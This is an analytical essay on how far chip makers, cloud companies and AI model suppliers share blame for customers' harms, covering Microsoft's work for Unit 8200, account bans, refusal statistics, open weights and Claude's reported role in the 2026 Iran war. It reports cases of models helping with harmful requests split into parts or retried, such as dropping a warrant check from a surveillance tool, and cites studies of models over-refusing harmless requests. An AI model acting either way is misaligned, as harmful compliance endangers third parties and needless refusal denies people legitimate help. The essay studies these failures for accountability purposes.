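The makers of the most advanced AI chips could learn more after a sale by checking roughly where each chip is. Under one proposal, a server at a known location sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. A different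 machine near the server cannot answer in the chip's place unless the smuggler extracts the key.

The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on export-controlled advanced chips and making sellers report chips that had ended up in the wrong place. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips and can help locate them.

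Makers could even disable chips remotely, for example by designing them to stop working unless the maker regularly renewed a digital licence. Nvidia opposes kill switches, arguing that hackers or hostile governments could use them to shut down its customers' machines. Customers might also stop trusting the chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that the chip had any back door.

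Nvidia's objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check, which cannot turn anything off. If a check is cheap and reliable, a maker that leaves it out can less easily excuse itself by saying it didn't know where its chips went. But a chip's location is a poor guide to how it is used, because someone in another country can rent a chip that is where its buyer promised and use it to plan an attack.

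None of this helps much with the cheap microcontroller in a drone. It may have no internet connection, and a chip that stopped working whenever it lost contact with its maker would be useless in an insulin pump.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the best-known standard for what companies should do about harm their business partners cause. They are not a treaty. They distinguish three ways a company can be connected to a harm.

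| The company's relation to the harm | What it should do | Repair for victims |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | It should provide repair or cooperate in it |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | It should provide repair or cooperate in it |
| It does neither, but a business relationship directly links its products, services or operations to the harm | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | It need not provide repair, but may help |

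Leverage is the power to change what the wrongdoer does. A company can sometimes increase it by offering incentives or acting with others. If a company stays in the relationship while the abuse continues, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should expect a change. The political scientist John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, wrote in a letter that ending the relationship must be an option when there is severe abuse and no progress within a reasonable time (Ruggie (2016)).

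A chip maker has almost no leverage over a Russian missile factory that buys through intermediaries, but it has a great deal over a distributor that depends on its products, so it should use that leverage. A cloud company deals with its customer directly and can withdraw the service, though this gives it less leverage if the customer can quickly move elsewhere.

Under the principles, a company is expected to help repair a harm it contributed to, but not one it is only directly linked to. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe their role as a link. The more a company adapts a service to a harmful project, or the longer it keeps providing the service after learning about the project, the less believable that description becomes.

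### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence for the Israeli army. In August 2025 a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian reported that the unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972's article, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, customized area of Azure.

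Leaked documents suggested that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about the surveillance of civilians.

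#### What the company could have known

In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft had announced that it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. The August article led it to hire the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which found evidence supporting parts of the article, including information about the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

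Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because it had promised to protect customers' privacy. That promise is a good reason for not having listened to the recordings, but it does not adequately explain why the first review found nothing, since the second review did not open the ministry's files either. Some of Microsoft's staff may also have known more than its headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at the Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out."

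*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. A company can act on what its employees know only if they tell it. But if it sends engineers to help an intelligence unit and fails to find out what they were building, it is partly responsible for its own ignorance.

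#### What it stopped

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for the unit. It continued to supply the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation, and to work on Israel's cybersecurity.

The decision probably came too late to stop the surveillance. According to a Guardian report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, seven weeks before the announcement. Intelligence sources cited in the report said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

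Microsoft had more leverage at the beginning. In 2021, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army's own servers could not hold everything the unit wanted to store. One source said buying more servers would have been cheaper than using Azure, so a refusal might only have delayed the project. Before building anything, Microsoft could still have insisted on knowing what kind of data the unit would upload. By August 2025, the unit had years of recordings and a strong reason to move them quickly.

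#### What it owed afterwards

If the journalists' account of the customized system is correct, Microsoft contributed to the surveillance, and its help was not neutral assistance in Hajdin's sense. If Microsoft sold the unit ordinary, secure storage and did not know what was in it, the company was at most directly linked to the surveillance until the article appeared. In October 2025, EFF, a digital rights group, and several other organizations asked Microsoft how it planned to provide reparations for any contribution to abuses. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not say which of these two descriptions was correct and offered Palestinians no repair.

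Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called on Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses, which could include much more than the services it had disabled. In May 2026 EFF and other groups asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. That month the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal inquiry, and the company put the subsidiary under Microsoft France, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. IHRB considers Microsoft's response a model for other companies, but notes that it was prompted by outside journalism rather than protests by Microsoft's own staff.

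In June Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews as circumstances change, and better ways for employees to raise concerns. It also said it would reconsider how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This may be the hardest reform, because an engineer with such a clearance may be legally forbidden to tell Microsoft what the customer is doing.

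## Whether hosted AI models differ because they take part and can refuse

Microsoft could say that it had not opened the files Unit 8200 stored on its servers. A company that runs a language model is more closely involved, because its computers must process every request to answer it. The company can also refuse individual requests. Whether this makes it more blameworthy than a chipmaker depends on who does what between the request and the answer.

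### One request, from login to ban

When the analyst in the invented strike is about to send the intercepted messages to the hosted model, the supplier has already checked the account. It may have asked for a phone number, blocked connections from certain countries or, for a customer as large as a defence ministry, signed a contract. Such checks stop casual users better than determined ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocks access from Iran, but according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people working for Iranian propaganda institutions got in using foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to run a fake-news operation.

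When the request arrives, the supplier's computers add instructions that the customer usually does not see. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) quotes a line from Claude's instructions that forbids giving information useful for making harmful substances or weapons. Another company that has built a product on the model can add further instructions. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* calls such a company an integrator and notes that it can often see what users ask. A separate program, called a classifier, may also scan the request and block it before the model responds.

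The model then answers or refuses. It refuses mainly because its developer trained it to decline certain kinds of request. The supplier normally keeps a record of the exchange, although some business customers arrange for it to keep none. If a monitor flags the exchange, an employee may read it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is, before banning the accounts and using what they learned to improve the company's defences.

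The account check, the classifier and the refusal can all prevent the analyst from getting the summary, but by the time an employee reads the record or closes the account, the commander may already have it.

### Acting again at each use

The microcontroller maker made its contribution long before the strike, but the model supplier's computers did new work for the analyst within two days of the commander's order. This matters to the model supplier's contribution because its help was recent and it had a new chance to withhold that help.

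The supplier could object that nobody at the company did anything that week. Its computers answered automatically, much as a telephone exchange connects a call. The company acted when it built the service and accepted the ministry as a customer, and since then it has at most failed to prevent misuse. If that is right, the company's conduct is easier to defend, because most people think helping a killer is worse than failing to stop one.

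But a supplier that serves a request automatically is still doing something, not just failing to prevent it. If a shop installs a vending machine that sells knives at night, the shop sells a knife whenever a customer buys one, even if the owner is asleep. Similarly, the analyst would have had no summary if the supplier's computers had done nothing. By contrast, failing to notice a dangerous customer, or to warn anyone about one, is an omission.

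OpenAI has faced both kinds of accusation. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University to decide whether the chatbot had aided or abetted the crime. OpenAI said that it bore no responsibility for the shooting. That investigation concerns what the model told the gunman, while the lawsuits over a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, also accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police.

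A supplier is not blameworthy merely because it acts at each use, since an electricity company also supplies its customers continuously. The more important difference is that a model fits its answer to the task. The same electricity could have powered the ministry's canteen, but the summary was useful only to someone who wanted to know about those buildings.

A Just Security guide to American criminal law treats detailed, targeted help as evidence that a company meant to assist a crime. Employees of the advertising site Backpage edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on how to get around the site's rules. Two of Backpage's officers pleaded guilty and courts convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case against FedEx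 four days into the trial.

A hosted model's help can be as specific as Backpage's, but its supplier offers the same service to everyone, as FedEx did. A machine that cuts a key to fit any lock a customer has photographed would give a burglar much more specific help than a screwdriver, but its owner would not have adopted the burglar's plan. In the screwdriver case, Jakobs blamed the shopkeeper who ground the tool to fit a particular lock, because nobody does that by accident. That inference is unsafe when a machine adapts its product for every customer. Still, the tailoring means the owner can do more harm than a seller of screwdrivers, and so has more reason to be careful about which keys the machine will cut.

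#### Charging by use

Many suppliers charge business customers by the amount of text the model processes, so they earn a little from every harmful request. Suppose the ministry pays $10 million a year, all requests cost the same, and one in a thousand helps with an unlawful attack. The supplier then earns $10,000 a year from those requests. It would have earned as much if the analyst had asked for help with a training manual, so charging by use does not give it a financial interest in the attack itself.

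Refusing the unlawful requests would cost the supplier $10,000, while losing the ministry as a customer would cost it $10 million. The supplier therefore has a reason not to look too closely at the ministry, but it can hardly plead that it could not afford to refuse a few requests, unless it expects the ministry to leave in protest. The supplier's financial interest also grows if the harmful work grows, for example if a long bombing campaign produces many more messages to summarize. The supplier then resembles the cloud company, which earned more as the intelligence unit stored more.

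### Seeing the content

Access to the content of requests matters because blame depends partly on what the supplier knew or should have known. Users sometimes disclose incriminating details that a chipmaker would not see in an order. The Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes covert influence operators who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to write briefings that openly described a plan to evade European trade controls.

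A computer can process a sentence without anybody at the company knowing what it means. No employee read the analyst's request in the hypothetical strike, so the supplier can fairly deny actual knowledge of it. But the supplier chose how sensitive to make its monitor and how many people to employ to check the results, and it should have known whatever reasonable monitoring would have found. It would have a good excuse for missing a single odd sentence among millions, but a poor one for missing a plain request to pick out civilian targets.

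#### When employees did read the messages

OpenAI had some kind of actual knowledge in the Tumbler Ridge case. In June 2025 its systems flagged a user's conversations, and the company banned the account. Eight months later the user killed eight people, six of them at a school. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. After the ban, the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

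Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits in September 2026 (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

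If the allegations are true, OpenAI's mistake was to ban the account without also reporting the threat. The ban stopped OpenAI from helping the user through that account, but it did nothing about the danger to other people and deprived the company of its best source of information about the user. Cutting off a dangerous buyer is often the most anyone can ask of a chipmaker, but a company that has read a credible threat can also report it.

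#### What the supplier cannot see

Some customers pay for privacy. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform hid their work by using a service that kept no record of content. Some military customers get even more privacy by running models on closed networks.

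A hospital has good reasons not to want a software company to keep its patients' records, so suppliers should not refuse every arrangement that limits what they can see. But a supplier that agrees not to look has partly chosen its ignorance, just as Britain partly chose its lack of control when it joined an F-35 programme that gave it no power to exclude a buyer. Suppliers should therefore find out more about a customer before signing a contract that will limit what they can see afterwards.

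A harder problem is that a harmful project can consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic says this made the Moscow procurement operation especially hard to detect, because asking for quotes and looking up suppliers are ordinary office work. OpenAI (2025) therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange on its own. Even this may fail, because people who misuse AI sometimes use different companies' models for different parts of the work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

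Suppliers partly make up for this by sharing what they find with each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI. So a supplier sees each request much better than a chipmaker sees how its chips are used, but it may not see the whole project much better.

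### Declining one use

The model supplier can decline the analyst's request without affecting a hospital that uses the same model, whereas the chipmaker has to accept some misuse or stop selling. The supplier therefore cannot excuse its help by pointing to the model's other uses.

The best objection is that models refuse some harmless requests and help with some harmful ones. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts. The situations came from Chinese and American court judgments and covered 269 types of offence, and another model judged whether each reply gave help. GPT-4o withheld help in about 57 percent of cases. Magistral, an open-weight model, withheld it in 15 percent of the Chinese cases and 25 percent of the American ones. The models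 were more careful about violent crimes than about common offences such as illegal gambling.

Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the best current ones help, but they show how much a model's willingness to help depends on its developer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a more recent study of how models refuse, compliance ranged from 8 percent for a small Llama model to 38 percent for a Qwen model. A customer refused by one model can often try another.

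Models also refuse when they should help. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) describes earlier research in which models refused harmless requests because of their wording. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, contains an alarming verb. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports the deeper fault that models refuse to help people get round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A model that refuses to help a dissident evade a censor, for instance, prevents no wrong, even though the dissident is breaking a rule.

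Even an accurate filter refuses many harmless requests when misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is seriously harmful, the same rate as for the bolt cutters. Out of a million requests, a filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. That is a real drawback, but withdrawing the model would stop only ten more harmful requests while blocking all 999,900 harmless ones. Most people whose requests the filter wrongly blocked could also rephrase them and continue.

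A wrong refusal can do more harm in biology, where the same knowledge may help to make a vaccine or a weapon and a model often cannot detect which the user intends. Anthropic's classifier largely let through two projects on venoms and toxins, because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. In such fields the supplier would control misuse mainly by choosing its customers, as a careful seller of dangerous chemicals does.

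#### What refusals achieved in practice

In Anthropic's cases, Claude refused some harmful requests but helped with others. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into parts. It refused to write a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese public security, but when the user tried again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In another case, it declined to help with covert interrogation but helped the same user recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

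Some of the help had lasting effects. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude omitted the warrant check from the part that compiles files on individuals. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so the ban did not shut it down. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

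Harm can also happen faster than a ban, and banned users can return. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen access key for about three weeks. In one of the group's attacks, they stole data in bulk within hours of the first break-in. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days and set up the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models.

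Refusing can still limit how much help a user gets. Anthropic's safeguards restricted a researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses to its weakest models, which gave much less help than the stronger ones could have. A supplier cannot excuse answering by saying that a rival would have done so, because this is the inconsequence argument again, and the supplier seldom knows how good the rival's answer would have been. The evidence suggests blaming suppliers more for answering openly harmful requests than for missing disguised ones.

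### When the model itself assesses the request

To refuse some requests and answer others, a model has to distinguish between them, which no chip does. If an employee had recognized that the analyst was helping to plan an unlawful attack and had written the summary anyway, the company would have had actual knowledge. The company might seem to have the same knowledge when the model's output identifies the danger.

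This seems to attribute to the company a belief that nobody in it holds. It would also reward the wrong suppliers, since a company could protect itself by selling a model that never assessed anything.

The figures from Wang and colleagues suggest a better way to understand the difference. They recorded both whether a model helped and whether it gave a responsible warning or guidance. On the Chinese cases, Mistral-3.1 helped 67 percent of the time and gave a warning or guidance 58 percent of the time, so it must have done both in at least 25 percent of cases. A model that does both is like a shop till that flashes "this customer is planning a burglary" and then completes the sale. The shop's owner may know nothing about the customer, but is responsible for installing such a till.

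The model's assessment therefore matters mainly as evidence that its supplier was careless. Once a model can identify a dangerous request, its developer may be able to train it to refuse with little extra work. A supplier that leaves out an easy and reliable assessment is no less at fault, for the same reason that the bolt-cutter company was at fault for skipping the identification check.

The way models refuse can also make it harder to see who made the decision. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that models mostly framed refusals in ethical terms and blamed the user's request, instead of citing the supplier's guidelines or their own limits. But the supplier trained the model to refuse. A user who wrongly gets a lecture would be better off if the model named the company's rule, because the user could then dispute it.

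### The power to watch and police customers

So far, each difference has seemed to give the supplier a reason to do more. The law professor Eugene Volokh warns that when companies accept such reasons, they also gain power over their customers. He calls this the Reverse Spider-Man Principle: with great responsibility comes great power. If courts or the public hold a company responsible for what its customers do, the company has to watch them, investigate them and sometimes stop them. People accept something like this from an employer but don't expect it from their landlord or phone company.

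Some American courts have limited liability for this reason. In the early 1900s, when prosecutors wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers, some judges said the companies should not police their customers' morals. In 1999 New York's highest court took a similar view of email providers. California's Supreme Court refused to hold landlords liable for renting to suspected gang members, partly because landlords would then turn away families whose ethnicity, clothes or teenage children made them look suspicious.

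Volokh accepts that most companies are already free to reject customers they dislike. They usually prefer not to, because policing customers costs money, offends innocent ones and invites demands for more policing. A rival can also attract business by promising not to judge anyone. If everyone expects companies to police their customers, these restraints weaken, because all the main competitors face the same pressure and each can blame its mistakes on the public's demands. Companies also hire staff whose jobs depend on policing and who may look for more policing to do. Volokh thinks something like this happened at the social media companies from the mid-2010s.

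Sellers of ordinary goods usually lost contact with a product after selling it, and they could not easily discover what a buyer was planning. These limits protected buyers, but Volokh argues that technology is removing both. If a car is in constant contact with its maker, people can demand that the maker stop it from driving to an extremist rally. AI also makes it cheap to search through what is known about a customer. The law expects companies to take reasonable care, and more precautions become reasonable as they get cheaper. For example, nationwide background checks became almost compulsory for many American employers once they were affordable, which made it harder for people with criminal records to find work.

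A hosted model fits this argument even better than the car does, because its supplier is in contact with the customer at every use and people discuss their illnesses, marriages and politics with the model. Suppliers also now face the pressure that Volokh predicted. One Tumbler Ridge lawsuit asks a court to make OpenAI keep out users whose accounts it has closed for violent misuse, Newsday reports. British Columbia has sued the company for not notifying the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*).

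Suppliers already use this power on a large scale. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million in six months. The bans cover every breach of its terms, including use from unsupported countries, so serious misuse did not necessarily grow sixteenfold. Users appealed against 398,000 of the later bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about 11 percent. Most banned users did not appeal, so nobody can tell from these figures how many bans were mistaken.

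#### Replies to Volokh

Leaving responsibility with users has its own dangers. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that AI companies use disclaimers and talk of users' freedom to avoid responsibility for their designs, and that blaming individuals draws attention away from regulation. They propose remedies including compensation, better design and product recalls. A company can often improve a design without investigating anyone, so it can accept more responsibility for its model without gaining much power over particular customers.

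The company hosting the model still gains power over what everyone can get help with, so the findings on blind refusal are worrying. But refusing a request is much less intrusive than a landlord's inquiries, because the model has to process the request anyway and can decline without building a file on the customer or telling anyone. Volokh's argument is therefore weaker against a duty to refuse plainly harmful requests than against a duty to report dangerous people.

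Refusal works worst against harmful projects made up of innocent-looking requests. To find these projects, a supplier has to keep records, link accounts and study people's behaviour over time, which is what Volokh fears. Society has to either accept more surveillance of everyone else or accept that some of these projects will be missed and not blame the suppliers.

Volokh is more comfortable with narrow duties that legislators define clearly, such as the rule that bars must not serve drunk customers. Psychiatrists have a duty to report credible threats against other people, and a similar duty for AI companies might have covered Tumbler Ridge. It would be harder to apply, though, because a company's employees, unlike psychiatrists, would be using messages to judge people they don't know, and could mistake someone writing a crime novel for a real threat.

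The argument also matters much less when the customer is an army. Volokh wants to protect ordinary people from companies that act like private police. A defence ministry does not need that protection, and the families in the school needed protection from it. A supplier can leave individual users much of their privacy and still ask a military customer hard questions.

### After the weights are public

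Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the four differences mostly disappear. When someone later uses a copy, the developer does nothing, sees none of the requests and cannot decline them. The model still assesses requests until a user removes its tendency to refuse. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes interviews with models altered in this way, which tended to describe themselves as tools. One replied that "the responsibility for the act lies with you." This is accurate in that only the user can still refuse, though it is not an argument about who is to blame.

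Once a developer has published a model for others to run, it is in much the same position as the chipmaker. Its blame depends on what it could foresee at the time of publication and on the tests and precautions it had completed by then. If a cloud company later runs the same model for paying customers, that company takes part in each use and can refuse. The differences come from hosting, not from the product being AI.

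Open weights are also about as complete an answer to Volokh's worry as possible, because no company is watching what users do. The dissident whom a hosted model wrongly refused can run a copy at home, and so can the intelligence service in Mali. A developer may weigh the benefit of that freedom against the harm before it publishes the weights. Afterwards, it cannot let the dissident use the model while keeping it from the intelligence service.

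### Blaming the model

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Florida's attorney general said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Florida law can treat someone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal. But ChatGPT is not a legal person, and Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot deserve blame at all, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

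Even if they are wrong, or some future model really can understand what it is doing and choose, its supplier would not be less blameworthy for that reason alone. When an employee commits a crime for a company's benefit, American law can hold both guilty, under a rule the Supreme Court established in 1909. Blomberg's point about free acts applies too, since one party can be fully to blame without being the only one. The supplier also trained the model, wrote its instructions and sold its work. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer false information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible anyway.

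Responsibility is harder to assign when a model does something nobody asked for. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a user who asks an AI system to commit one crime may escape liability if it commits an unrelated one that the user neither intended nor foresaw. If the supplier could not have foreseen that crime either, blaming the model would not compensate the victim, because a model has no money of its own. Any duty to repair the harm would still fall on the people and companies behind it.

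## Language models in military operations in 2026

In the hypothetical strike, the language-model supplier had the analyst's request on its own computers. Anthropic had no such record when the US military used Claude in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Once the Pentagon had the model, Anthropic could see little more of how it was used than a chipmaker can see of how its chips are used.

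### From Anthropic to the targeting screen

Claude was used in the war as part of the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir makes for planning military strikes. The system came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was the programme's first technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after protests and Palantir replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

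In Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Maven also proposed which unit should strike a target, how to approach it and what munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude's role was narrower. The New York Times (2026) reported that it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not create targets directly.

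The military had its own version of the model, called Claude Gov. In a later lawsuit, neither side disputed that Anthropic had little control over it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down after providing the finished model. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

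Anthropic therefore could not see each request, an ability that makes the supplier of an ordinary hosted model easier to blame. It could still train each new version to decline certain requests, and before delivering anything it could decide what to demand in the contract.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

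The planners seem to have believed that the whole site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported that US Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance for the school. But a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder reported that the military also missed a note that the site was a school.

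In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the strike on an Iranian school. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had told Bloomberg that the error resulted from flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

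These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Trusting software too much is a human error, and software that draws on an old database can repeat the database's mistakes faster than a person would. It remains unknown whether Claude handled any of the information about this site. If it did, nobody has said publicly whether it made the mistake worse or passed it on unchanged.

The Pentagon could probably answer that question, but as of late October it had not published its inquiry. It opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April and that Central Command has held on to it since. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and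 needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

The complexity of the case does not seem to excuse the whole delay. A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first and later said he would accept the investigation's results.

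### Who made the decision

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" but said this kind of use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The Pentagon also says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, EconoTimes reports. Critics say the military relied too heavily on AI and that civilians died as a result.

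A human's decision to strike best protects a supplier from blame when that person knew what they were attacking. The commander in the invented case read that families were living in the school and ordered the strike anyway. Under the legal rule about later actors, an earlier contributor is not liable if someone else *deliberately* caused the harm. If the officers at Minab thought they were attacking a naval base, they did not deliberately attack a school, and the rule gives much less protection to anyone whose product misled them. However, the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, so the officers' state of mind is in dispute.

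If the strike was a mistake, the suppliers could not have been accomplices to a plan to kill schoolchildren, because there was no such plan. They could still have been careless, for example by selling a system that made it easy to approve a target without checking how old the information was.

How much protection a human decision provides depends on how well the human could check the recommendation. According to Stan, the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked at once and may have prepared some targets long before, so the average doesn't show how long an officer spent on each. But an approval is a weak safeguard if the officer sees only the information that produced the recommendation. An officer who had only the old coordinates might have approved the strike on the school even after an hour's thought.

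Critics also point to Maven's record at recognizing objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data reported in 2024 showed that Maven was roughly 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old and concern a different task from Claude's. They also do little to explain Minab, where the reported problem was outdated information about a building.

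### Whether a supplier should know its own role

Amodei's ignorance is a good excuse for not stopping the strike. Anthropic could not have read a prompt about Minab, and it had no way to switch Claude off. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, a supplier should have known something only if it could have discovered it with reasonable effort, and no effort in February would have revealed this target.

Anthropic's inability to see how the military used its model is a weaker excuse for not knowing in June. The company had agreed to supply the model for intelligence work despite this limit, and it could at least have asked for a contract requiring the Pentagon to tell it, after any strike that killed many civilians, whether Claude had been involved. Secrecy would have been an obstacle, but not an obviously decisive one, since the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret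 facility clearance. Being told after a strike would also have given the company no power over the operation.

Anthropic would need such a report to learn of any fault in Claude, correct it, and decide whether it owes the victims anything. If Claude had no part in the strike, the company would bear no blame for the deaths, but it would still have accepted an arrangement in which it might never find out whether Claude was involved.

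Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, so it also had reason to worry about the human supervision it depended on. A company that thinks its model needs supervision should want to know how much time and independent information the supervisors have.

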